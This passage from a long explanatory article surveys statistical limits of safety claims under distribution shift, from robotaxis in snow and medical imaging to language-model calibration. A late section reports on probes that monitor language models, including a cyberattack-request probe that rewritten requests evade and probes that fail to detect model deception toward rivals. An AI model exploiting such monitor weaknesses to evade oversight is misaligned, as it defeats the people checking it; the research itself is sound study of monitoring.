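| Fatal crash | 0.017 | 3,600 times | 180 million |

So a system that drove 50,000 miles without a crash could still have a crash rate 18 times the human one. The mileage needed also grows as human driving gets safer. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts the death rate for 2025 at 1.10 per 100 million miles, down from 1.19, which would raise the last figure in the table to about 190 million.

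The human rates cover all weather, and people probably crash more often per mile in snow. A fair comparison would use the human rate in snow, but mileage statistics rarely record the weather. Waymo says the lack of data on how much people drive in each condition is a frequent obstacle, and its human benchmark covers as little snow as its own crash data.

By June 2026, Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles or Atlanta, which its tables show as a 100% reduction from the human benchmark in both cities. In Los Angeles, 67.1 million miles without such a crash give an upper bound on the rate of 0.04 per million miles, well below the human benchmark of 0.15. Atlanta's 8.6 million miles give an upper bound of 0.35, which is above the benchmark of 0.22. A fleet no better than human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of the same record in Atlanta.

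### Thousands of miles in a few storms

The rule of three treats every mile as a separate test, but miles driven in one storm share a temperature, type of snow and state of the roads. Suppose the 50,000 miles came from 25 storms, and the software fails only in a kind of storm that the fleet has not driven in. The company then has only 25 tests of how common such storms are. Solving (1 − p)^25 = 0.05 gives p = 11%, so up to one storm in nine could be of the dangerous kind. Spreading the same mileage over 100 storms would lower that bound to 3%.

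Salako and Zhao (2022) suggest in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* that an autonomous vehicle may make several mistakes in a row when driving conditions change suddenly. Their model includes the probability that one failure directly follows another. They found that assuming failures are independent can make a safety claim too optimistic, though in some cases the claim remains conservative.

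They also found that a perfect record can justify less confidence than a record with a few failures. A likely reason is that isolated failures, unlike a perfect record, provide evidence against clustering, which makes the successful miles between them more informative.

### Safety drivers and near misses

When a safety driver is on board, a crash-free record reflects the software and the driver together. If the driver would prevent nine out of ten crashes, the upper limit that 50,000 crash-free miles place on the software's own crash rate rises from 60 to 600 crashes per million miles.

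Engineers can fill part of this gap by simulating what the car would have done without each takeover and counting the cases that would have ended in a crash. The 95% bound rises with each simulated crash, from 3/n with none to 4.7/n with one and 6.3/n with two. If drivers took over 50 times in 50,000 miles and two of those takeovers prevented crashes, the bound is 126 per million miles. This is far tighter than 600, but it depends on how realistically the simulation reproduces the snow and the other road users.

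Near misses, such as a car coming within two seconds of a collision, are more common still. If they happen once every 1,000 miles, 50,000 miles of driving would include about 50, enough to estimate their rate to within roughly 30%. A company could then learn fairly quickly whether near misses are more frequent in snow than in clear weather, but converting them into a crash rate requires a further assumption.

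### Borrowing evidence from another season

A 95% bound does not mean that the failure rate has a 95% probability of being below it. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that such a probability requires a prior, a probability distribution describing what the assessor believed before the test. When the data contain no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior. For 50,000 failure-free miles, two standard priors meant to express ignorance give bounds of 60 and 38 failures per million miles.

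Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, recommend building actual knowledge into the prior because it is "better to be candid than conservative". But when a company enters a new climate, most of its knowledge comes from the old one, and the assessor's task is to find out how far that knowledge still applies.

In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) ask the assessor for only a few beliefs and calculate the most pessimistic conclusion compatible with them. Their example is a vehicle that has driven in a city through autumn and winter and continues into spring and summer. The assessor is 80% confident, for each season, that the probability of failure per driving scenario is at most 1 in 10,000, and 90% confident that it is no higher in summer than in winter, because difficult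 scenarios fall from 14% to 9% of the total.

After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the assessor can be 84.4% confident that the summer failure probability is at most 1 in 1,000. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this to 89.9%. About 120 more summer scenarios would have the same effect, so the method discounts old evidence by a factor of about eight even when conditions get easier.

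The argument for reusing the old evidence fails when a car moves into snow, because no assessor could reasonably be 90% confident that driving in snow is at least as safe as driving without it.

### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction guarantees how often a model's error stays within a margin, whatever the model is. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, describe a fast version, split conformal prediction. Suppose engineers want a margin that covers a lidar system's error in measuring the distance to the car ahead 90% of the time:

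1. They train the model and then leave it unchanged.
2. They run it on 19 new readings for which they know the true distance. The errors, in metres and sorted by size, are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6 and 2.4.
3. They add one to the number of readings and multiply by the desired coverage: 20 × 0.9 = 18.
4. They use the 18th-smallest error, 1.6 m, as the margin. If the model then estimates a distance of 30 m, the interval runs from 28.4 to 31.6 m.

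If the next reading's error is ranked with the 19 old errors, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places. In 18 of those places it is no larger than 1.6 m, so the coverage is 18/20, or 90%. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, though the margin will be wide.

The argument requires the old and new readings to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Readings from January in Minneapolis are not exchangeable with calibration readings from July in Phoenix.

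Even with exchangeable data, 90% coverage is only an average, so a margin can fail on every reading from any condition that makes up less than a tenth of the data. If snow makes up 8% of the data, for example, the margin could miss every snowy reading and still reach 90% by covering 97.8% of the others (0.92 × 97.8% ≈ 90%). If snow makes up 30% of the data in a new city, the same margin's coverage falls to 68%.

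Engineers can instead calculate a separate margin for each kind of weather. This takes at least 9 readings of each kind for 90% coverage and at least 999 for 99.9%. The readings should also come from different storms, for the same reason that the miles in the rule of three should.

### Reweighting for a new climate

Tibshirani and colleagues extended the method to covariate shift, where only the frequency of inputs changes. Each calibration error gets a weight equal to the new frequency of its input divided by the old frequency. In the example, suppose the two largest errors, 1.6 and 2.4 m, came from snow, and snow rises from 10% of readings to 50%. Each error from snow then gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each error from clear weather gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56.

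The new reading also gets a weight, and the method treats its unknown error as infinitely large. If the new reading is from clear weather, the weights add up to 20, and the margin has to cover errors holding at least 90% of that weight, or 18. The 17 clear-weather errors and the smaller snowy one have a combined weight of only 14.4. Including the larger snowy error brings the total to 19.4, so the margin widens from 1.6 to 2.4 m.

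If the new reading is snowy, the total weight is 24.4, and the margin has to cover errors with a total weight of 22. All 19 errors together have a weight of only 19.4, so the margin is infinite. This is the correct result, because two snowy examples are too few to support any 90% guarantee in snow.

Uneven weights reduce the amount of useful data. A common estimate of the effective sample size is

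(Σw)² / Σw²

which is about 7 for these 19 readings. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) considers a rare group with a weight of about 21. Guarantees that scale with the largest weight then behave as if the calibration set were 21 times smaller. Snow would have a weight of 20 if it rose from 0.5% to 10% of miles, as in the first example.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, aiming for 90% coverage. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2% of cases without a shift and 82.2% after they changed the mix of inputs. Weighting brought coverage back to 90.8%, though it varied more from trial to trial. They knew the true weights because they had created the shift. A company would have to estimate the weights from unlabelled recordings in the new city, and recordings from an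 unusually mild winter, like Denver's in 2025–26, would give the wrong weights.

In weather, the method can fail in two further ways.

**The old data may contain nothing like the new climate**, in which case no weighting can make them represent it. If the fleet has driven only in Phoenix and never met wet snow, the old frequency of wet snow is zero, and calculating its weight would require dividing by zero. *KMM-CP* (2026) formally requires that any input that can occur in the new conditions must also have been possible in the old ones.

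The right answer for a given reading may change in a new climate. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a patch of lane with no lidar points contained a car 0.1% of the time in clear air and 6% of the time in dense fog. Giving clear-weather readings of empty patches more or less weight leaves their error rate at 0.1%. A guarantee based on them would look valid but understate the error rate for empty patches in dense fog by a factor of about 60. Engineers can detect this only with labelled readings from real fog.

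### Coverage measured in robots and driving perception

In *KEPT*, Kim and Kim (2026) applied conformal prediction to a ground robot that mapped walls with lidar in a smoke-filled building. They estimated smoke thickness in each direction by comparing the share of laser pulses that returned to the share expected from the map, a method that requires no labels. They calculated a separate safety margin for each of four smoke levels. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) predicts the motion of a simulated robot at a snow-covered junction with icy patches. The table shows how often the margins covered the true error.

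| Test | Target | Measured coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke, one margin for all levels (Kim and Kim) | 90% | 87.3% in the thickest smoke, 91.3% in the clearest air |
| Smoke, separate margins (Kim and Kim) | 90% | 90.0% overall |
| Simulated tunnels and caves, margins from simulation (Kim and Kim) | 90% | 96.4% in tunnels, 87.7% in caves |
| Snowy junction, one margin (*Local Conformal Calibration*) | 90% | 85.9% to 99.8%, depending on the region |

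The results fit the theory, since a single margin covers too little in some conditions and too much in others. The effect in the smoke test is too small to be certain, because the 95% interval for the thickest smoke, 82.6% to 91.5%, includes the target. The shortfall in the simulated caves is clearer, with an interval of 86.5% to 88.9%. At the snowy junction, a method that used camera images to recognise icy areas reached 90% without any calibration data from that junction.

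Kim and Kim's guarantee applies to one small cell of the map at one moment. A trip passes through thousands of cells, so even with 90% coverage for each cell, almost every trip could include an error.

Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, added margins to the boxes drawn by a camera detector. They trained the detector on BDD100K and tested it on CODA, another driving dataset. The margins contained the true box 72% of the time, above the guaranteed 60%. But they set the margins using other CODA images, so the shift affected only the detector. The test therefore doesn't show whether the guarantee would hold with calibration data from the old conditions. The 72% also counts only objects for which the detector drew a box.

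Taylor and colleagues included missed objects. Their per-weather thresholds, which kept misses below 20%, come from a related method, conformal risk control. It picks the strictest confidence threshold for which

(n · average miss rate + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ 20%

where n is the number of calibration images. A single threshold for all weather exceeded the 20% limit in fog in 98% of 200 random splits of the data. The method also has a floor. Between 11% and 18% of objects got no box even at the lowest confidence score, so no threshold could guarantee a miss rate below that.

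When the future mix of weather is unknown, engineers can use the widest margin needed for any known type of weather. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tested this approach on many mixtures of 26 groups of data. Coverage always met the target but was far higher than necessary. A vehicle using this approach would keep the same following distance in sunshine as in a blizzard. In a storm worse than any in the calibration data, errors could still exceed the margin.

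### Bounding risk without data

Where a company has no data from the new conditions, it has to replace the data with an assumption. Three approaches are available.

| Approach | What it limits | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case physical model | Speed at which the vehicle can still stop in time | Real conditions are no worse than the assumed worst case |
| Stress tests by severity | Failure rate in each range of severity | Failures do not become rarer as severity rises |
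| Extrapolation from near misses | Crash rate | Crashes continue the pattern of near misses |

A guarantee from a worst-case physical model can be derived without knowing how often anything happens. Suppose a vehicle reliably detects obstacles at 30 m, reacts in half a second and never meets a friction coefficient below 0.1. It can always stop for a stationary obstacle if it stays below 26 km/h. If wet ice lowers the coefficient to 0.05, a vehicle travelling just below that speed needs about 56 m to stop, so it hits an obstacle detected at 30 m. The guarantee therefore holds only if the limits on detection and friction hold, and it does not cover a lorry that slides into the vehicle from behind.

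Kim and Kim used a similar braking rule for a simulated drone in a tunnel. The drone was allowed to fly only where it could brake before reaching the safety margin around the walls. It entered the margin in 8 of 189 flights, compared with 27 for a standard planner, and reached its goal slightly more often (132 flights against 126). However, in 15 flights in clear air it never set off, because the planner rejected every route. A robotaxi with an overly cautious rule could likewise avoid accidents but fail to make trips.

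In stress tests, engineers measure failure rates at several severities and assume the worst rate within each range. In an invented example, a detector misses 1% of obstacles at a visibility of 200 m, 4% at 100 m and 30% at 50 m.

| Visibility | Share of driving in the new climate | Assumed miss rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 200 m | 93.9% | 1% | 0.94% |
| 100–200 m | 5% | 4% | 0.20% |
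| 50–100 m | 1% | 30% | 0.30% |
| Below 50 m | 0.1% | 100% | 0.10% |

The overall miss rate is then at most about 1.5%, calculated with the weather formula from the start of the section, using upper limits in place of measured rates. Nobody tested below 50 m, so the table assumes that the detector misses everything there. An operating limit at 50 m would remove that row.

It is difficult to choose a scale on which failures actually increase. Visibility is a reasonable scale for fog. Snowfall rate is a worse one for snow, because light wet snow at 0 °C can block a radar more than heavy dry snow at −15 °C. If the tests use simulated weather, the bound also depends on the simulation being at least as harsh as real weather.

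### From near misses to crashes

Extrapolation from near misses uses extreme value theory, the statistics of rare, extreme observations. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) applies it to time to collision, the number of seconds until two road users would collide if neither changed course or speed. Researchers collect all the cases below a threshold, fit a curve to them and extend it to zero seconds, which is a crash. With a threshold of u seconds, the fitted probability that a near miss becomes a crash is

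(1 + ξu/s)^(−1/ξ)

where s describes how spread out the near misses are and ξ how quickly the tail of the curve dies away. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−u/s).

Small changes in ξ have large effects. Suppose a fleet records 200 near misses in 50,000 snowy miles, with u = 2 seconds and s = 0.4 seconds.

| ξ | Near misses that become crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0% | 0 |
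| −0.1 | 0.1% | 4 |
| 0 | 0.7% | 27 |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 69 |

200 near misses are often too few to distinguish between these values of ξ, so the estimate could be anything from no crashes to about 20 times the human rate.

The 2026 review *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* describes a study that used this approach with data from autonomous vehicles' own sensors on main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. These cities get little snow, and two problems would arise in a snowy city.

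First, the same time to collision can mean different levels of danger. A car travelling at 50 km/h that is two seconds from a stationary vehicle has 28 m left. That is twice its stopping distance on dry asphalt but less than a third of its stopping distance on ice, where braking alone cannot prevent the crash. A curve fitted on dry roads would give the same risk for both cases.

Second, a vehicle can't record a near miss with something it never detected. If fog hides a pedestrian from every sensor, the car may pass half a metre away and log an uneventful trip. The near-miss data used to predict crashes would then lack warnings of the crashes that bad weather is most likely to cause. Roadside sensors and drones can record some of these near misses, although fog and snow impair them too.

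## Which lessons carry over to other AI systems

The methods for handling bad weather depend on features that many other distribution shifts lack. Engineers can identify fog and snow as hazards before a car encounters them. An instrument independent of the car's software can measure the severity of fog as visibility in metres. A car that can't drive safely in the conditions can usually stop. Fog also doesn't change in response to improvements in the detector.

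The table shows how far this applies to medical image models used at a new hospital or with a new scanner, and to language models given new kinds of tasks.

| Feature | Driving in bad weather | Medical images | Language models and agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can be named in advance | Mostly | Scanner models yes, changes in patients and staff less so | Prompt length and language yes, most new tasks no |
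| Independent measurement | Visibility sensors, rain gauges | Human readers, and patient outcomes after a long delay | Rarely |
| Scale of severity | Metres, millimetres per hour | Experimental similarity scores | Only for simple properties such as length |
| Stopping is an option | Usually | Yes, a radiologist can take over | Easy in a chat, harder halfway through an agent's task |
| Does not adapt | Yes | Mostly | No, users can change their prompts |

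### A breast-screening system meets newer scanners

Google's mammography system gives each case a cancer score and recommends calling the woman back for tests if the score passes a threshold. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests of the system. The first used past mammograms from 115,973 women at five UK screening services. The second ran the system on 9,266 new cases at 12 London sites in the winter of 2023–24, without affecting anyone's care. The original thresholds were based on data from 2016.

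The system ranked the new cases as accurately as the old ones, with an AUROC of 0.98 for both. But at the original thresholds it would have called back far too many women, so the team raised the thresholds after about two weeks.

| Share of women called back | AI, original threshold | Human first reader, same period | AI, adjusted threshold | Human first reader, same period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
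| Service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

A model can still rank cases well after a shift that makes its threshold useless. If a newer scanner adds five points to every score, women with cancer still score higher than women without it, but more women in both groups pass a fixed threshold. The scanner does seem to matter. In the older data, the system would have called back 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic machine and 6.3% of those imaged on an older Hologic machine. Kelly and colleagues also point to changes in the mix of cases and in the human readers, who had started to call back fewer healthy women.

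A threshold can also become too strict. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two chest X-ray models on images from one US hospital and tested them at Stanford and in Hanoi. At the original hospital, one model flagged 42% of edema cases (fluid in the lungs). At Stanford it flagged one of 121, although its scores still separated edema cases from the others fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.83.

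### What a hospital can measure

A hospital knows when it buys a new scanner, so it can test the software on that scanner before relying on it. But it can't measure the software's accuracy as quickly as a weather station measures fog. Only 73 of the 9,266 London cases had a cancer that screening detected, and Kelly and colleagues' full check on the older cases needed 39 months of follow-up. They therefore adjusted the thresholds in London using the call-back rate, aiming to keep it within two percentage points of the human reader's. Service 1 just met that target and Service 2 missed it by about three points.

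The call-back rate can rise because a scanner inflates the scores or because more women have cancer. Comparing it with the human readers' rate for the same women helps to distinguish these causes, much as a separate visibility sensor checks a car's own estimate. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the human readers had also changed since 2016.

The severity of a distribution shift is harder to grade in patient data than in fog. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) scores how much each patient differs from the patients in the development data. Prediction errors increased with this score at every hospital tested, but more steeply at some than at others. Because the same score can correspond to different amounts of error at different hospitals, it can't yet serve as an operating limit the way 100 m of visibility can.

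Hospitals have a good way to stop using an AI. UK screening already uses two human readers, so a service can switch the AI off and return to normal practice. It would then lose the time saved, which Kelly and colleagues estimate at 32% of reading time when the AI replaces the second reader.

The right answer can also differ between hospitals. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues, 2025) examines software that outlines multiple sclerosis lesions, using scans from four centres and outlines by seven annotators. When the annotators changed, differences in how they drew the lesions accounted for an average loss of 7.4% in the overlap score. When the centre changed, differences in scanning accounted for 6.5%. Both figures varied widely between cases. Differences between annotators change P(y | x), so giving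 more weight to scans that resemble the new hospital's would not correct for them. Annotators of driving data also make mistakes, but their labels don't affect whether a car is present behind the snow.

### A monitor that points the wrong way

Chapagai and colleagues also tested whether a hospital could detect individual errors without labels. The model's confidence, measured as the score's distance from the threshold, separated correct flags from false ones with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.69. This is only modestly better than guessing, but at every site, keeping the more confident half of the flags lowered the share of false ones, by 6 to 14 percentage points.

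A further check used heatmaps, which show the parts of an image that most influenced the model, on the assumption that a flagged finding is more credible if the heatmap is concentrated on the chest. For one of the models, findings with more concentrated heatmaps were slightly more often wrong at the training hospital, once confidence was taken into account, and more often right in Hanoi. A monitor fitted at the training hospital therefore treated concentrated heatmaps as a sign of error when in Hanoi they were a sign of accuracy, and its AUROC there was 0.023 lower than with confidence and a simple consistency check alone. Much of the reversal probably came from the different mix of findings at the two sites. In driving, an estimate of visibility from the contrast of known landmarks is less exposed to this problem, because the physics of fog is the same from one city to another.

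### Does a language model know when it is wrong?

Developers can ask a language model to state how likely its answer is to be right. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained two models to do this on 30,000 maths problems. The models received one reward for correct answers and another for stating a confidence close to their actual success rate. The table shows how well the larger model's confidence worked on other kinds of question.

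| Test | Correct answers | Calibration error | AUROC for telling right answers from wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, as in training | 82% | 2 points | 0.80 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 58% | 3 points | 0.73 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 57% | 11 points | 0.86 |
| SimpleQA (hard factual questions) | 5% | 40 points | 0.67 |

Confidence learned from maths carried over well to science, at least in the larger model. The smaller model's AUROC on GPQA was only 0.59. On SimpleQA, the larger model was right 5% of the time, and its average confidence was about 45% if it was overconfident throughout. The training still helped, because it reduced the calibration error from 89 points to about 40.

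The SimpleQA result fits a broader pattern. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026) found that commercial models were most overconfident on hard tests and often underconfident on easy ones. A model's stated confidence is therefore least reliable on hard questions, where users most need a warning.

It is also difficult to predict which changes will make a language model's confidence unreliable. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) tested ten changes to familiar tasks, such as adding typing errors or switching language. On one task, the probability a model assigned to its answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.93 when the researchers lengthened the prompts, but 0.49, no better than guessing, when they rephrased them. Rephrasing has no obvious unit of measurement, so an operator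 could not set a limit on it in advance. Methods based on internal features that cause the model's answers were more robust.

### Monitors that read internal states

A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. One standard design, trained on short prompts, missed 10% of harmful short prompts and 88% of harmful long ones, in which large amounts of code surrounded the request.

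Training the same design on long prompts cut the share of harmful long prompts it missed to 1.3%, but training cost 22 times as much. A new design that looks for the most suspicious short stretch of text missed 3.0% without being trained on long prompts, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts. A different design missed none of the harmful long prompts but flagged 82% of the harmless ones.

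Of the shifts discussed here, prompt length is the most like fog, because engineers can name it, measure it exactly and test at several lengths. But a user who wants to get past a probe can keep rewriting a request, and Kramár and colleagues report that their improvements did little to stop users who do this.

Deception has no such scale. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) trained five probes on pairs of conversations in which the instructions called for honesty or deception but the model's replies were identical. Three of the probes had an AUROC of 1.000 on similar data. Four of the five scored above 0.95 on a new dataset in which the instructions again defined the deception, but the best score was 0.71 on role-playing conversations, where the deception was in the reply itself. Another team's probe on a much larger model scored 0.96 on the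 same role-playing data, so the weakness may depend on model size.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows how a probe can fail completely while the information remains available. In a simple game, language models learned to tell an ally the value of a secret bit and a rival the opposite. A probe trained to read the true value from conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, so it ranked them almost perfectly backwards. With allies, the true answer and the expected answer are always the same, so the training data can't show which one the probe has learned to read. The snow datasets have the same problem, because snowfall and the number of points per car rose together.

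A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000, so the failure came from unfamiliar input rather than information loss, although the second probe also had about twice as many training examples. The fix required labelled conversations with rivals, and developers would not have comparable labelled examples for a model that deceives in a way nobody has anticipated.

### Predicting whether an agent will succeed

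Agents are language models that carry out tasks in many steps. In *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, Cao (2026) tested software that watches a coding agent, predicts whether it will succeed or fail, and stops the run early once the prediction reaches 95% confidence. The data covered 4,989 runs by ten agents on 500 tasks. Cao trained the predictor on some agents and applied it to others.

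The predictor's errors were usually similar for any two new agents, with a median difference of 2 percentage points for success and 4 for failure. But it consistently overestimated the success of GPT-5 mini by about 14 points and the failure of Claude Opus 4.6 by about 11. An average over all agents would have hidden both errors. Cao could not reproduce these errors on a second benchmark, so they may not be fixed properties of those models.

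Stopping does little harm in a benchmark, where nobody depends on the unfinished run. But an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's files may leave them in a worse state than before it started, just as a car may put its passengers in danger by stopping on a low stretch of road that is about to flood.

### Accuracy on old data and new data

A developer who can't measure accuracy in a new setting might try to predict it from accuracy in the old one. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 image models and found that this often works. For many pairs of old and new datasets, the models lay close to a straight line:

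Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. For small images with simulated fog, the line explained 99% of the variation among 790 models.

Suppose one model scores 90% on old data and 80% on new data, and another scores 95% and 88%. A line through these two points on probit-scaled axes predicts that a model with 98% on old data will score about 94% on new data. A company could use this method to estimate how a new version of its detector will perform in a snowy city, but it would first need to score a few earlier versions on labelled snowy data. Without that data, it can still guess which version will do best, but not how large the drop will be. Likewise, it was possible to guess which of the five lidar detectors would do best in real fog, but not how much their scores would drop.

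*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) proposes a way to estimate accuracy on new data without labeling it. The method measures how often pairs of models give the same answer on old data and on new data. Where accuracy on the two kinds of data follows a line, agreement tends to follow nearly the same line. An earlier, simpler method takes the models' agreement on new data as an estimate of their accuracy. In theory this requires well-calibrated confidence, but *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that it ranked performance well on two shifted datasets where calibration was poor, with rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.98.

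Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. In the most relevant one, models with 95% accuracy on tissue slides from the old hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on slides from a new hospital, where staining and imaging differed. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) later showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that the relationship can even reverse. If the training data has wrong labels and many features irrelevant to the task, models that do better on old data can do worse on new data.

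The choice of score matters too. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) measured a model's perplexity throughout training. Perplexity is high when the model gives the right answer a low probability. On familiar data, it fell as performance rose, with a correlation of −0.94, but on unfamiliar data, the version of the model with the best accuracy had one of the worst perplexities, so a developer who chose by perplexity would have rejected it.

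More accurate models are not reliably better at recognising unfamiliar inputs. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 image models and found that detection of unfamiliar images improved as accuracy rose to about 76%, then declined slightly. A company that upgrades its perception model therefore has to test its runtime monitor again.

### Can broader training remove the problem?

Supporters of broader training argue that a large and varied enough dataset leaves few inputs that are really new. The Gemini probe supports this argument, since training it on long prompts removed nearly all of its misses on long prompts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two vision-language models on images with misleading cues, such as an object in an unusual setting. Training on more kinds of cue helped the models handle kinds they had not seen, though their accuracy on ordinary images fell.

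Many medical models also lose little performance when used at a new hospital. The review *Radiology artificial intelligence* compared results at the original and outside hospitals in 77 studies. Performance fell by 6% on average, and by 10% or less in 60 of the studies. But the worst drop was 44%, and *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) cites another review in which 24% of 86 algorithms did substantially worse on outside data. Published results may also be too favourable. In *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis*, only 18.8% of studies tested their models on outside data, and the review suggests that teams with stronger models may be more inclined to run such tests.

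iCAD trained its commercial mammography system on about 6 million images from more than 100 sites, but the system still performed much worse on some scanners than on others. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) tested it on 22,673 Swiss mammograms in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*. With one threshold for all scanners, it caught 91% of cancers on Siemens machines but only 66% on Philips ones. A separate threshold raised the Philips figure to 77%, compared with 94% for radiologists without AI. The Philips group included only 35 cancers, so these figures are uncertain. Blum and colleagues think the likely cause is that most of the training images came from other manufacturers. If they are right, more Philips images could fill the gap, so this case does not show that AI systems can't learn to handle rare conditions, as sceptics might argue.

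The sceptics have a better argument, based on counting rare conditions. Suppose a developer sorts 100,000 drives by their most unusual condition, and 200 of these conditions occur only once. The Good-Turing estimate, a standard method, is that about 0.2% of future drives will have a condition that is missing from the data. More data lowers this share, but slowly if there are many rare conditions. The estimate assumes that future drives come from the same places, so the share would probably be higher in a new climate.

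Both sides can be right, because the first mostly measures average performance and the second is concerned with the remaining 0.2%. How much that 0.2% matters depends on the fallback. A screening service could send every doubtful case to a radiologist at little cost. In a fleet making 100,000 driverless trips a day, about 200 would fall in the 0.2%, and in each one the car would have to recognise the problem early enough to stop safely.
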